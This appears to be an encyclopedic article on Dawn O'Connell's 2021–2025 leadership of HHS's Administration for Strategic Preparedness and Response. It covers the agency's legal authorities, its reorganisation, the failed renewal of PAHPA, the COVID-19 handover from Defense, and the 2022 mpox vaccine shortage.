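# Dawn O'Connell as head of HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, 2021–2025

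## The office, its legal duties and O'Connell's appointment

Dawn O'Connell, an American lawyer and former congressional aide, was Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from June 2021 to January 2025. The Assistant Secretary leads the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which prepares for pandemics, natural disasters and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and sends medicines, equipment and medical teams when they happen. ASPR was an Office until July 2022, when HHS raised its rank and renamed it an Administration. O'Connell ran it through the later part of the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 mpox outbreak, and in October 2023 she signed federal guidance for companies that make DNA to order.

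The Assistant Secretary's powers come from a law Congress passed in 2006. Senators and officials have disagreed for years about whether that law makes the Assistant Secretary the person in charge of a health emergency or only that person's chief adviser.

### Why Congress created the post

The law is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA). Its stated purpose, as quoted by Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, is to improve the country's medical readiness for emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural".

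The first of these emergencies were deliberate attacks. According to ASPR (2026), federal medical teams set out on 11 September 2001 without clear direction, and some waited at staging areas that did not match the need. Supplies moved better, with a prepacked consignment from what was then the National Pharmaceutical Stockpile reaching New York within seven hours. This was the stockpile's first use in a real emergency. Weeks later someone sent anthrax through the post, and the stockpile's staff had to get antibiotics to affected communities across the country. Congress responded with a 2002 law that gave the stockpile a statutory basis and a wider mission. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 then made it easier for the government to develop and buy medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, tests and devices for use in a health emergency.

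HHS already had an Assistant Secretary for Public Health Emergency Preparedness when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Hospitals had to evacuate patients while transport and communications were failing, and the federal medical response was poor enough that Congress replaced the post. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) came directly out of that failure, according to Craig Vanderwagen, Kevin Yeskey and Jennifer Alton in The Hill's *COVID shows US needs stronger legislation for effective public health agencies*. Vanderwagen was the first Assistant Secretary under the new law, Yeskey was a later deputy, and Alton drafted the Act as a Senate aide. PAHPA moved the old post's staff and functions to the new one and put the federal disaster medical teams under it.

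### Duties and programmes

Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints the Assistant Secretary with the Senate's consent. The Assistant Secretary reports to the Secretary of HHS and is the Secretary's principal adviser on federal medical preparedness and response. The job includes deploying HHS medical personnel and coordinating the medical response with other federal bodies, states, tribes and hospitals. The Assistant Secretary also oversees the advanced development and purchase of countermeasures, and sends Congress a five-year budget plan for them every March.

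Congress has amended the Assistant Secretary's list of duties several times. In 2019 it required the Assistant Secretary to work with the Director of National Intelligence and others to maintain a current assessment of security threats. In December 2022, eighteen months into O'Connell's term, it required annual exercises and regular appearances before two congressional committees.

Most of the money and staff sit in a handful of programmes:

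- The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which PAHPA also created, pays companies to take countermeasures through the late stages of development. Bloomberg Law's *Obama Alum Nominated to Oversee Pandemic Preparedness Agency* (2021) described it as the agency that finances countermeasures against emerging diseases, COVID-19 among them.
- The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal reserve of medicines and supplies for emergencies that exhaust what states and cities have. ASPR has run it since 2018.
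- The National Disaster Medical System sends medical, veterinary and mortuary teams to places that cannot cope alone. It dates from the 1980s, when a central aim was to care for large numbers of military casualties, as ASPR's *Ready When America Needs Us* (2026) recounts, and civilian hospitals in the system still stand ready to take wounded troops if military and veterans' hospitals fill up.
- The Medical Reserve Corps is a network of local volunteers, about 268,000 people in more than 700 units by ASPR's 2026 count. HHS started it in 2002, after doctors and others had turned up at disaster sites in 2001 with nobody to organise them.

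ASPR also gives grants to prepare hospitals for a surge of patients.

The Secretary decides whether a disease or another threat, such as a bioterrorist attack, amounts to a public health emergency. The Assistant Secretary can advise on the decision but cannot make it. A declaration allows HHS to make special grants and contracts and relax certain rules. It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

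The President can separately declare a national emergency or, under the Stafford Act, a major disaster. Stafford Act declarations bring in the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, not HHS. Presidential declarations can be in force at the same time as a public health emergency declared by the HHS Secretary, as they were for COVID-19.

### The dispute over who is in charge

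Richard Burr, a Republican senator from North Carolina, helped to write PAHPA. On 24 June 2021, the day the Senate confirmed O'Connell, he told colleagues that the Assistant Secretary is in charge during a public health emergency, and that this is not "a political or a personal choice for any administration" (Burr 2021, *Confirmation of Dawn O'Connell*). He said the Obama administration had nonetheless chosen otherwise for Ebola, as had the Trump administration for COVID-19.

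The wording of the law is weaker than that. The U.S. Code section on the post gives the Assistant Secretary "lead responsibility" for emergency policy and strategic direction, but only within HHS, and makes every duty subject to the Secretary's authority. The phrase "in charge" does not appear. For dealings with other agencies, the usual verb is "coordinate". The section gives no general power to direct FEMA, or even the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of HHS but has its own director. Burr can fairly claim to know what its drafters intended, but a President who prefers another arrangement is not obviously breaking the law.

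Burr, the senior Republican on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, came close to conceding the point in the committee's white paper *Reforming and Strengthening ASPR* (2021), released the same day. The paper cites Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise that simulated a pandemic, after which HHS reported that the authorities for its own leadership and for ASPR's role were insufficient and unclear. Burr's first recommendation was that these authorities be "clearer and more specific".

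During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, the Obama White House set up its own structure and named Ron Klain to coordinate the response. CDC tracked cases and issued guidance. Burr recalled at O'Connell's nomination hearing that the Assistant Secretary at the time had a much narrower task, organising a network of American hospitals to take Ebola patients.

Trump moved authority over the COVID-19 response from the Secretary of HHS to the Vice President, and FEMA took over ASPR's coordinating role after the national emergency declaration of 13 March 2020. The Senate HELP Committee paper gives examples of the problems that followed. FEMA told Rhode Island's governor that a truckload of protective equipment had arrived, but state health officials found the truck empty. The hospital ship *Comfort*, which was not designed for highly infectious patients, had 500 beds available but treated about 180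 people during its three weeks in New York.

These examples illustrate the problems of having an agency without medical expertise run a medical response. They are weaker evidence that an Assistant Secretary in charge would have done better, because the same paper lists serious weaknesses in ASPR: a small regional presence, limited knowledge of the supply chain and no reliable shared information on what states needed. Funding was also late. HHS could initially transfer only $52 million to ASPR. Congress appropriated $3.1 billion on 6 March 2020, a week before FEMA took over, and officials took weeks more to approve the spending.

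Vanderwagen, Yeskey and Alton, writing in The Hill early in the Biden administration, similarly spread the blame among conflicting national plans, political intervention, infighting within HHS, a decade of low funding and disregard for PAHPA. They also credited ASPR with a critical part in setting up Operation Warp Speed, the programme in which BARDA and the Department of Defense backed the first COVID-19 vaccines. They wanted ASPR strengthened, with full-time staff in every state and a four-star uniformed public health officer in charge, although some people were ready to dismiss it as a failed experiment.

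In December 2022, Congress created a pandemic office inside the White House. Under the U.S. Code, its director is the President's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness and response. The Assistant Secretary remained principal adviser to the HHS Secretary.

### O'Connell's route to the post

O'Connell spent twelve years on Capitol Hill, starting as a legislative aide to John Spratt, a Democratic congressman from South Carolina, and serving the last four as his chief of staff. In 2001 she had to leave her office there on 11 September and again, for several weeks, after the anthrax letters. She joined HHS in early 2011 as deputy chief of staff, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, and became senior counselor to Secretary Sylvia Burwell in June 2016. At HHS she worked on the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, refugees, unaccompanied children at the border and a government-wide plan against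 antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

In June 2017 O'Connell became director of the US office of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. She managed CEPI's dealings with the American government and with industry, and ran a round table of institutions with a stake in getting epidemic vaccines developed and used. After the 2020 election she worked on health nominations for the Biden transition. She returned to HHS in January 2021 and became the Secretary's senior counselor for COVID-19, coordinating the department's response.

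The post of Assistant Secretary was meanwhile vacant, and Nikki Bratcher-Bowman was serving in an acting capacity, according to GAO's *Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response*. Burr was already complaining about the delay in filling the post (Senate HELP Committee, *Ranking Member Burr Raises Concerns about Biden’s Assistant HHS Secretary*). The White House announced O'Connell's nomination on 19 March 2021, and Biden formally nominated her six days later to succeed Robert Kadlec (Biden, 2021, *Nominations Sent to the Senate*).

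At the 8 June hearing, transcribed in the Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations of Dawn O'Connell and Miriam Delphin-Rittmon* (2023), O'Connell set out three priorities: ending the pandemic quickly, rebuilding worn-out emergency capacity, including the stockpile, and preparing for whatever came next. Burr asked whether the law put the Assistant Secretary in charge. "I do agree," O'Connell replied, adding that when she returned to HHS in January she was surprised to find the Coast Guard, acting for FEMA, coordinating inside the department. Burr then asked what the Assistant Secretary should have been doing during Ebola, when O'Connell was in the Secretary's office. She would not say why Secretaries organise responses as they do, and promised only to lead future ones.

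Bill Cassidy, a Republican from Louisiana, raised a more practical and more basic problem than Burr had, since a clear legal mandate is of little use to an organisation that cannot buy and ship things at scale. He argued that large emergencies would inevitably fall to FEMA, despite its lack of medical staff, because it knows how to spend billions of dollars and HHS does not. O'Connell answered that the Department of Defense had been supplying the logistics and contracting skill, and that one of her first decisions would be how much of that skill to bring into HHS. Cassidy also worried that staff would sit idle between pandemics, and O'Connell agreed that any new capacity needed a peacetime use.

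The one open disagreement came when Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, asked why HHS had taken $850 million meant for rebuilding the stockpile and spent it on unaccompanied migrant children. O'Connell said that, as she understood it, Congress had added the money for that purpose and the stockpile had lost nothing. Collins said that was not her understanding.

No senator at the hearing asked O'Connell about being a lawyer rather than a physician, although two of her questioners, Cassidy and Roger Marshall, were doctors. Burr came nearest when he mentioned in passing that he was not asking her to weigh in on the science behind BARDA's decisions. Her background differed from her predecessors'. Vanderwagen was a physician, and Kadlec had spent 26 years as an Air Force officer and doctor, according to Holland's *Alumnus Nominated as New HHS Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response*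 (2017). O'Connell has degrees in literature from Vanderbilt and law from Tulane. The law requires no medical degree. Since 2019 it has directed the Assistant Secretary to draw on experience in emergency preparedness, biodefense, countermeasures and related subjects, and O'Connell had considerable experience of that kind. Sean Kaufman, the 2026 nominee, is not a physician either. He holds a master's degree in public health, according to AACOM's *HELP Committee Holds Nomination Hearings for ASPR and CDC Leadership* (2026).

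The Senate confirmed O'Connell by unanimous consent on 24 June 2021. Burr, who had helped arrange the vote, again regretted how long the nomination had taken but praised her qualifications, citing her time in Congress and at HHS. She left office in January 2025 and has since become a lecturer and senior fellow at Harvard, an adjunct professor at the University of Maryland and principal of Health Security Strategies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dawn O'Connell*.

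## The July 2022 change to an operating division and the powers still missing

In July 2022 HHS turned ASPR from a staff division into an operating division. A staff division supports the Secretary with work such as finance, communications and policy, while an operating division runs programmes itself, as CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do. O'Connell had asked for the change from Secretary Xavier Becerra, who made it without going to Congress. It gave her more control over ASPR's hiring, contracting and finances but no new legal powers, which she asked Congress for in 2023.

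### What the new status brought

O'Connell told ASPR staff about the change to an operating division by email before HHS announced it on 22 July 2022. She argued that the organisation had outgrown its status as a staff division. It had always run some operations, such as BARDA and the National Disaster Medical System. Then it took on the stockpile in 2018, the public health supply chain in 2020 and, at the start of 2022, the HHS Coordination Operations and Response Element (H-CORE), which handles large responses. O'Connell wrote that each addition pushed ASPR "against the limits of a typical Staff Division".

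In practice, the change mainly gave ASPR more control over hiring and contracting. HHS's Assistant Secretary for Administration had held key responsibilities for both, and these would now pass to ASPR. The new name took effect at once, but HHS expected the full transition to take one to two years. O'Connell also planned a wider reorganisation for the second half of 2022, and wanted the new status settled first so that she could design the structure around it.

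Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm called the move an "administrative change". O'Connell kept her title and the same legal duties, so the move did not settle whether the Assistant Secretary is in charge during an emergency, as Senator Burr maintained. A week after the announcement, former health officials said in Bloomberg Law's *US Pandemic Revamp Raises Worry of ‘More Cooks in the Kitchen’* (2022) that the change was unlikely to clarify which part of the government would take charge in a future pandemic. They were right about the law, because the Assistant Secretary still had no general power to direct CDC, even though ASPR now ranked alongside it.

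The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had raised the same problem in January 2022, when it added HHS's leadership and coordination of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government operations. GAO said it had found persistent failings for more than a decade, including unclear roles, incomplete data and inconsistent communication with the public. Better contracting and hiring would not directly help with any of these.

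O'Connell finished the wider reorganisation in early 2023. It gave a permanent place to the supply chain and domestic manufacturing work that ASPR had built up during COVID-19. It also made the Strategic National Stockpile an office reporting directly to O'Connell, who said that she wanted to see more of what it was doing and hold it to account. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Cassidy said that poor management of the stockpile had left doctors and nurses using expired protective equipment, and he recalled a picture of masks going to the dump just as the pandemic began. But management was only part of the trouble. The stockpile also needed money to buy equipment, which the new reporting line did not provide. O'Connell later said that it had last bought protective equipment during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, ten years before COVID-19.

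### What O'Connell asked Congress for

PAHPA's main provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2023, and O'Connell wanted Congress to add new powers when it renewed them. She argued for this before the Senate health committee on 4 May, in a hearing published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Preparing for the Next Public Health Emergency* (2024), and before a House subcommittee a week later. She told both that the new status and the reorganisation were "the two most transformational steps available to me"; the other changes she wanted needed legislation.

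The largest request concerned contracting. Early in the pandemic, HHS could not sign contracts fast enough, so it agreed with the Department of Defense that Defense would buy on its behalf. Over three years, Defense executed more than $90 billion in contracts for HHS.

Defense had a legal advantage as well as more experience. When it paid a company to develop a prototype, such as an experimental vaccine, and the prototype worked, it could give the same company a production contract without competition. ASPR had to open the production contract to competition. Defense used its power to buy five of the six COVID-19 vaccines. O'Connell asked for the same power, along with authority to buy experimental supplies and finished products quickly. The agreement with Defense was due to end with the fiscal year, on the same day as the PAHPA provisions, and she warned that Defense has its own duties and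 might not be free to help next time.

Competition for contracts helps keep prices down, since a company that knows it will get the production order has less reason to charge less. In a pandemic, though, a few months' delay to a vaccine will usually do far more harm than a high price. The case for skipping competition is weaker for routine purchases between emergencies, and O'Connell did not say in her opening statements which purchases should be exempt.

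She also wanted permanent authority to pay for construction. The emergency COVID-19 laws had allowed ASPR to help build privately owned factories for protective equipment and other supplies, but that authority would end when the COVID-19 money ran out. With permanent authority, ASPR could continue this work and extend it to critical medicines that would otherwise come from China.

On staffing, O'Connell told the senators that ASPR had relied on FEMA and the Coast Guard early in the pandemic, and had struggled to fill important jobs during the hurricanes, tornadoes and outbreaks of 2022. She asked for direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip much of the usual federal recruitment process, and for flexible pay, because private employers paid her experienced responders much more, often for less demanding work. In her written statement, she made a narrower request for permanent direct-hire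 authority for the National Disaster Medical System. Congress had already granted this several times, but only temporarily, in spending laws.

One request, for authority to run a working capital fund, arose from ASPR's new status. Many operating divisions have such a fund, which pools money for central costs and shows how it is spent. ASPR had begun to build one while it was a staff division, using authority delegated from the Office of the Secretary. After ASPR became a separate agency, a change meant to strengthen its administration, HHS determined that it could no longer use the delegated authority and would need its own from Congress.

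O'Connell made two smaller requests in her written statement. She asked Congress to renew ASPR's advisory committees on children, older people and people with disabilities in disasters. She also asked for federal liability coverage for Medical Reserve Corps volunteers, which states had told ASPR they wanted. With that coverage, ASPR could send the volunteers, most of whom have some medical credentials, to emergencies such as hurricanes, and would need its more expensive disaster medical teams less often.

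### Performance before powers

The House hearing took place on 11 May 2023, the day the COVID-19 public health emergency ended. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the health subcommittee, acknowledged that ASPR wanted new authorities to go with its new status. He said the committee should first examine how well ASPR had handled COVID-19 and whether it had properly used the powers it already had (House Energy and Commerce Committee, transcript of *Preparing for and Responding to Future Public Health Security Threats*, 2023).

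Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the full committee, was harsher, describing ASPR's early COVID-19 response as "one crisis after another". She had heard concerns about its leadership, its use of money and its management of the stockpile, and had heard from people who had offered BARDA ideas and services "to no avail". She questioned whether ASPR, which was created to lead on preparedness, had been able to lead. She thought its job in an emergency was to coordinate and support companies, states and local bodies.

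Some of this concerned 2020, when O'Connell was not in government and FEMA had taken over much of ASPR's role. She did not defend the early response, and told both committees it would be "management malpractice" for ASPR to look and act as it had at the start of the pandemic. She treated the failures of 2020 as the reason for her requests: HHS had needed the Defense Department to make purchases for it, and FEMA and the Coast Guard to provide staff, because it lacked the legal means to buy or add staff quickly.

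The two sides barely addressed each other's arguments. Making ASPR prove itself before it received new powers would leave it just as weak in the next emergency if it had failed for lack of authority, but if the cause was bad management, new powers would let it make expensive mistakes faster. The $90 billion in Defense contracts supports O'Connell's case because it shows that HHS could not do its own emergency buying, but it does not show how much of the difference came from Defense's legal powers and how much from its thousands of experienced contracting staff. Cassidy had already raised HHS's inexperience at O'Connell's nomination hearing. Her strongest answer was that she was already building an acquisitions office, which the new status allowed, but in May 2023, less than a year into the transition, there was little to judge it by.

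Democrats on the House committee were more sympathetic. Anna Eshoo of California, who had worked with Burr on the original PAHPA legislation, credited BARDA's support with 69 FDA approvals, licences and clearances, and said the agency needed more money and authority. Outside Congress, Paragon Health Institute sided with the sceptics. It wanted lawmakers to review recently created authorities before adding more, to avoid duplication and waste. Congress had created some only five months earlier in the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which included provisions on the stockpile and incentives to make critical medical products in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*.

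### The renewal that did not pass

O'Connell's main requests made little progress even among senators who wanted to renew the law. Bob Casey, a Democrat, and Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced a renewal bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2333* (2023), on 18 July 2023 with Cassidy and the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders. The committee approved it 17 to 3, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs*.

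The Senate HELP Committee's section-by-section summary of the bill, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, lists no new contracting power, construction authority, flexible pay or working capital fund for ASPR. It does not mention direct hiring either, although the bill would have renewed the National Disaster Medical System through fiscal year 2028. The bill would have given O'Connell her advisory committees and written into law the Assistant Secretary's role in leading decisions about which countermeasures the country needs.

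The full Congress never passed it, and many PAHPA provisions expired on 30 September 2023. ASPR and the post of Assistant Secretary remained. In November, a stopgap spending law extended some of the lapsed provisions until 19 January 2024, including authorities for BARDA, the Assistant Secretary and the disaster medical system, as Axios (2023) reported. Congress later moved the date to 31 December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024), and then to 30 September 2025, according to the report's 2025 update. O'Connell worked under short extensions like these for her last sixteen months in office.

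Several disputes held up the renewal, and few had much to do with ASPR. Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) described how arguments over COVID-19 had crowded out questions about stockpiles and drug shortages, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, was giving the programmes new scrutiny. House Republicans and Democrats also disagreed about whether the bill should give FDA more power over drug shortages, according to Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* (2024).

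The renewal came closest to passing in December 2024, when congressional leaders put it into a large end-of-year spending package. Members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope, and Congress removed the renewal along with much else. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, written for the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), also blames the number of programmes in the bill and the more urgent need to fund the government.

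Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began a new attempt in 2026. They asked interested groups for their views and introduced a bill on 24 November. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that the lapse of the core authorities in 2023 has created uncertainty for health agencies and for the companies that make countermeasures. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

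ASPR has also been pressing for renewal. Its *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026) describes what happened when Super Typhoon Sinlaku flooded one of the two dialysis centres on the Pacific island of Saipan. ASPR's regional coordinators helped arrange for the other centre to take its patients. When that centre lost power, they worked with FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers to get it one of the island's few generators. No patient died. ASPR argues that such work depends on the authorities PAHPA gives the Assistant Secretary. The response is a good example of the coordinators' work, but it took place more than two years after the core provisions first expired, so it is weaker evidence that the delay has done harm.

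O'Connell's request to make direct-hire authority for the National Disaster Medical System permanent is still unresolved. ASPR asked Congress in *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (September 2026) to consider direct-hire authority for the system, more than three years after her request.

### Factories without customers

O'Connell returned to the House health subcommittee in June 2025 as a private citizen to testify about making medical supplies in the United States. She told members that when she took over ASPR in 2021, she wanted a stockpile that could last the first 90 days of an emergency and American factories that could quickly raise production after that (O'Connell, 2025).

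The first Trump administration started the manufacturing programme through the agreement with Defense. Under both administrations, ASPR funded American production of masks, gloves, gowns, tests, and the swabs and vials used in testing. O'Connell set up a permanent office to run the work and refilled the stockpile with American goods where possible. As the shortages eased, ASPR moved on to the active ingredients of medicines and the materials for making them.

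She was frank about what went wrong. Demand for protective equipment fell quickly after the worst of the pandemic, and some of the companies ASPR had backed did not survive. Federal incentives for hospitals to buy American N95 masks came too late to make much difference, and some government departments sought waivers to keep buying imports. The government announced tariffs on foreign supplies, then delayed them until there were enough American producers to meet demand. The delay was a reasonable precaution, but the producers needed customers in the meantime.

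The construction authority O'Connell requested in 2023 would not have saved companies that had no buyers, and ASPR could not make hospitals or other departments buy from them. Her 2025 proposals gave much more attention to demand. She wanted the government to decide which products must be ready on the first day of an emergency, and to invest in making them at home or nearby with enough spare capacity to raise output fast. She also wanted it to sustain a market for them between emergencies through incentives, carefully chosen tariffs and reserves held by manufacturers. She did not estimate the cost, but hospitals would probably bear part of it, since they had been buying imports largely for their lower price.

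### ASPR since January 2025

In March 2025, before that testimony, HHS had announced that it would move ASPR into CDC as part of a department-wide reorganisation. O'Connell urged HHS to keep ASPR as a separate agency, partly so that its supply chain work would have senior leaders' attention. She also asked officials deciding on job cuts to spare the small team that ran that work, and said she could not tell from outside how many of its members were left.

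The merger had not happened by late 2026. ASPR still operates under its own name and describes itself on its website as an operating division, in much the same words O'Connell used in 2022.

ASPR's direction has changed more than its status. John Knox, who ran ASPR as Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary in early 2026, presented a plan for 2026 to 2029 that stressed simpler processes and better internal communication. He was also carrying out an executive order that moves responsibility for disaster planning from the federal government towards the states. Murphy reports that under the order states would judge and manage their own readiness, including their supplies of protective equipment and countermeasures. O'Connell had spent much of her term trying to build up that capacity in the federal government.

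In April 2026 the White House chose Sean Kaufman to be Assistant Secretary. Kaufman had been a senior adviser at CDC and had worked on outbreaks of anthrax, SARS and West Nile virus, according to ASTHO's *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026). At his hearing in July, Cassidy, by then the committee's chairman, attacked him for his past criticism of vaccines. The committee approved him anyway on 30 July (Roll Call, *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate*, 2026), with every Democrat opposed.

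Cassidy's vote depended on an assurance from HHS officials that Kaufman would stay out of vaccine policy and would not have the final say on some matters, such as mRNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines. *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward in Senate committee*, from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, reported the assurance. Vaccines are among the most important countermeasures that the Assistant Secretary is supposed to oversee, but the Secretary has authority over all the post's duties, which leaves room to give some of them to someone else.

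In a notice dated 22 October, ASPR (2026) called Kaufman Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary, the title Knox had held. That suggests the full Senate had not yet confirmed Kaufman.

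## The COVID-19 and mpox responses

When O'Connell took office in June 2021, the government already had plenty of COVID-19 vaccine. A year later mpox, then called monkeypox, reached the United States. ASPR's stockpile held only 2,400 doses of a vaccine that the government had spent more than $1 billion developing.

### COVID-19: taking over from the Defense Department

A month into the job, O'Connell told the Senate health committee in *The Path Forward* (2021) that the federal vaccine programme had delivered nearly 390 million doses. Her *ASPR Testimony on the Federal COVID-19 Response* (2023) gives the total as 953 million by February 2023, so about two-fifths of those doses had gone out by the time of her 2021 testimony. CDC had counted about 677 million injections when it stopped tracking them in May 2023, which means that more than a quarter of the delivered doses went unused or unrecorded.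 Some surplus was sensible, since running out would have done far more harm than throwing vaccine away.

O'Connell's main task was to continue Operation Warp Speed's work without the military. The operation had become the Countermeasures Acceleration Group in April 2021, and the Department of Defense still led most of its vaccine work, with 76 officials from the armed services. HHS and the Department of Defense had agreed to dissolve the group by 31 December 2021. From October, Defense officials trained their HHS counterparts for about a month, then stayed to assist while HHS staff ran the work. ASPR's H-CORE took over on 1 January 2022.

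GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), published that month, questioned whether HHS was ready. HHS had assessed its staffing for seven areas of work and found enough people for three. In the other four, which included security and the supply and distribution of vaccines, GAO found no strategy for filling the gaps the military would leave. HHS rejected GAO's recommendation on staffing, and GAO reworded it but stood by it.

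According to O'Connell, H-CORE and CDC had supplied vaccines to 106,000 places and treatments to more than 64,000 by early 2023, and the government had distributed 21.6 million courses of treatment. These figures are good evidence that deliveries did not break down, but GAO's concern was never fully tested because the Defense Department kept buying for HHS until September 2023.

ASPR's stockpile of N95 masks grew slightly, from 517 million in July 2021 to 531 million in January 2023, even though the agency gave the public more than 282 million in between through pharmacies and health centres. Its stock of gloves rose from 525 million to 4.8 billion, while its stock of surgical masks fell by about a quarter.

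### Home tests and the commercial market

In January 2022 President Biden promised to mail a billion free home tests to Americans. The Omicron variant had been driving up cases since December, so the tests were late for the wave that had increased demand for them. ASPR and the Postal Service had delivered more than 720 million tests by February 2023.

To get that many tests quickly, ASPR bought them abroad. At a September 2022 hearing, published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Stopping the Spread of Monkeypox* (2024), Senator Collins objected that iHealth, which she called a Chinese company, had received $1.3 billion. That was roughly four times the value of the contract held by an American manufacturer with a large presence in Maine. O'Connell replied that American companies were supplying pharmacies and schools at the time, and that ASPR had imported tests to avoid emptying the shelves.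 She said that since the spring ASPR had committed to buying only American tests.

O'Connell's answer is convincing for January, when tests were scarce. It is less convincing for the American factories, in which ASPR had invested over $8 billion, because their sales fell once the wave passed and a large federal order had already gone elsewhere. In September 2023, HHS announced $600 million for twelve American manufacturers and resumed free mailings of tests.

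HHS moved COVID-19 products to the commercial market, where insurers and patients would pay for them. An Eli Lilly antibody treatment went first, in August 2022. Updated vaccines followed in September 2023 and the antiviral Paxlovid that November. O'Connell had said the timing would depend on each product's regulatory status and on whether its maker could supply the whole country. CDC paid for uninsured adults' vaccines until August 2024.

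### Project NextGen

The first COVID-19 vaccines prevented severe illness much better than they prevented infection, and their protection faded. In April 2023 the Biden administration announced Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme to develop longer-lasting vaccines, vaccines that could stop infection in the nose and throat, vaccines against a wider range of coronaviruses, and new antibody treatments. BARDA ran it with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

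HHS announced $1.4 billion in awards that August, including $326 million for a Regeneron antibody. In June 2024 BARDA agreed to pay up to $453 million for a trial comparing Vaxart's vaccine tablet with an approved mRNA injection in about 10,000 people. Operation Warp Speed had promised to buy huge quantities of vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. NextGen mostly paid for research and trials, so companies had less reason to hurry or build factories early. No NextGen vaccine had reached the market when O'Connell left office.

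In May 2025, under the next administration, HHS announced a $500 million project for universal vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses. In August it began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines.

### Why the mpox vaccine ran short

JYNNEOS, made by the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, protects against both smallpox and mpox. The government had bought it mainly in case of a smallpox attack, to protect people who could not take the older vaccine, ACAM2000, because they had weak immune systems.

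The stockpile had once held far more of the vaccine. Almost 28 million vials had passed their three-year expiry date by 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and officials chose not to replace them. They instead funded a longer-lasting freeze-dried version, which FDA had still not approved in 2022. On 18 May, the day the first American case was reported, Bavarian Nordic announced that BARDA had exercised an option for freeze-dried doses. These were to be manufactured in 2023 and 2024, according to Precision Vaccinations' *13 Million Freeze-Dried Monkeypox* (2022).

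O’Connell (2022), in *Stopping the Spread of Monkeypox*, set out what the government owned that day:

- 2,400 doses in the stockpile, mainly for laboratory workers. Since each person needs two, they were enough for 1,200 people.
- 1.4 million vials in frozen storage at Bavarian Nordic.
- Enough bulk vaccine for another 16.5 million vials, waiting for the company to freeze-dry it.

Officials had made most of these choices before O'Connell arrived, and they were defensible for smallpox because bulk vaccine keeps for years and ACAM2000 was the first line of defence. But they left the country poorly prepared for an outbreak that would double every week or two. Healthcare Dive reported that, for three years from 2019, ASPR had also suspended its annual reviews of what the stockpile should hold, while the expert group behind them reorganised.

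The 100 million or more doses of ACAM2000 help explain why officials sounded so confident. "We have the vaccines and treatments we need to respond," O'Connell said in June, according to Medical Xpress (2022). But ACAM2000 contains live virus that can multiply in the body. It causes heart inflammation in about one in 175 recipients, according to CIDRAP's *Monkeypox epidemic control hinging on scarce vaccines*. It is also unsafe for people with weakened immunity, and mpox was spreading mostly among men who have sex with men, many of them living with HIV.

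### Orders, filling and inspection

At the September hearing, O'Connell defended ASPR's speed by comparing its orders with the number of known cases. The table combines her account with CNN's reporting.

| Known US cases | Vials ordered | From | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36,000 | Filled reserve | Late May onwards |
| 13 | 36,000 | Filled reserve | By about 10 June |
| 35 | 300,000 | Filled reserve | In batches, many in July |
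| Under 50 (10 June) | 500,000 | Bulk | Autumn |
| Thousands by late July | 5 million | Bulk | Late 2022 to early 2023 |

The first three mpox vaccine orders were prompt, but delivery was slower. A news report quoted in Hot Air's *As monkeypox spread in NY, 300,000 vaccine doses sat in Denmark* (2022) describes piecemeal shipments of doses that were already in vials.

The rest of the filled reserve, about 800,000 vials, came from a production line that FDA had not yet approved. Approval was not due until the autumn, but FDA and BARDA brought it forward. The company shipped vials to the United States in advance so that they could go out as soon as the line was approved, but FDA did not approve it until 26 July, ten weeks after the first case.

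Critics focused on the bulk vaccine. HHS waited 23 days to order any of it put into vials, and by then Bavarian Nordic had taken on other customers. An HHS spokesperson told CNN (2022) that the department had been "thoughtful" because vaccine loses years of shelf life once it leaves bulk storage. That is a weak reason for such a small first order, which was 500,000 vials, or 3% of the bulk supply. It is also hard to reconcile with O'Connell's testimony that ASPR was watching Europe, which was two to three weeks ahead, and expected cases to climb just as fast in the United States.

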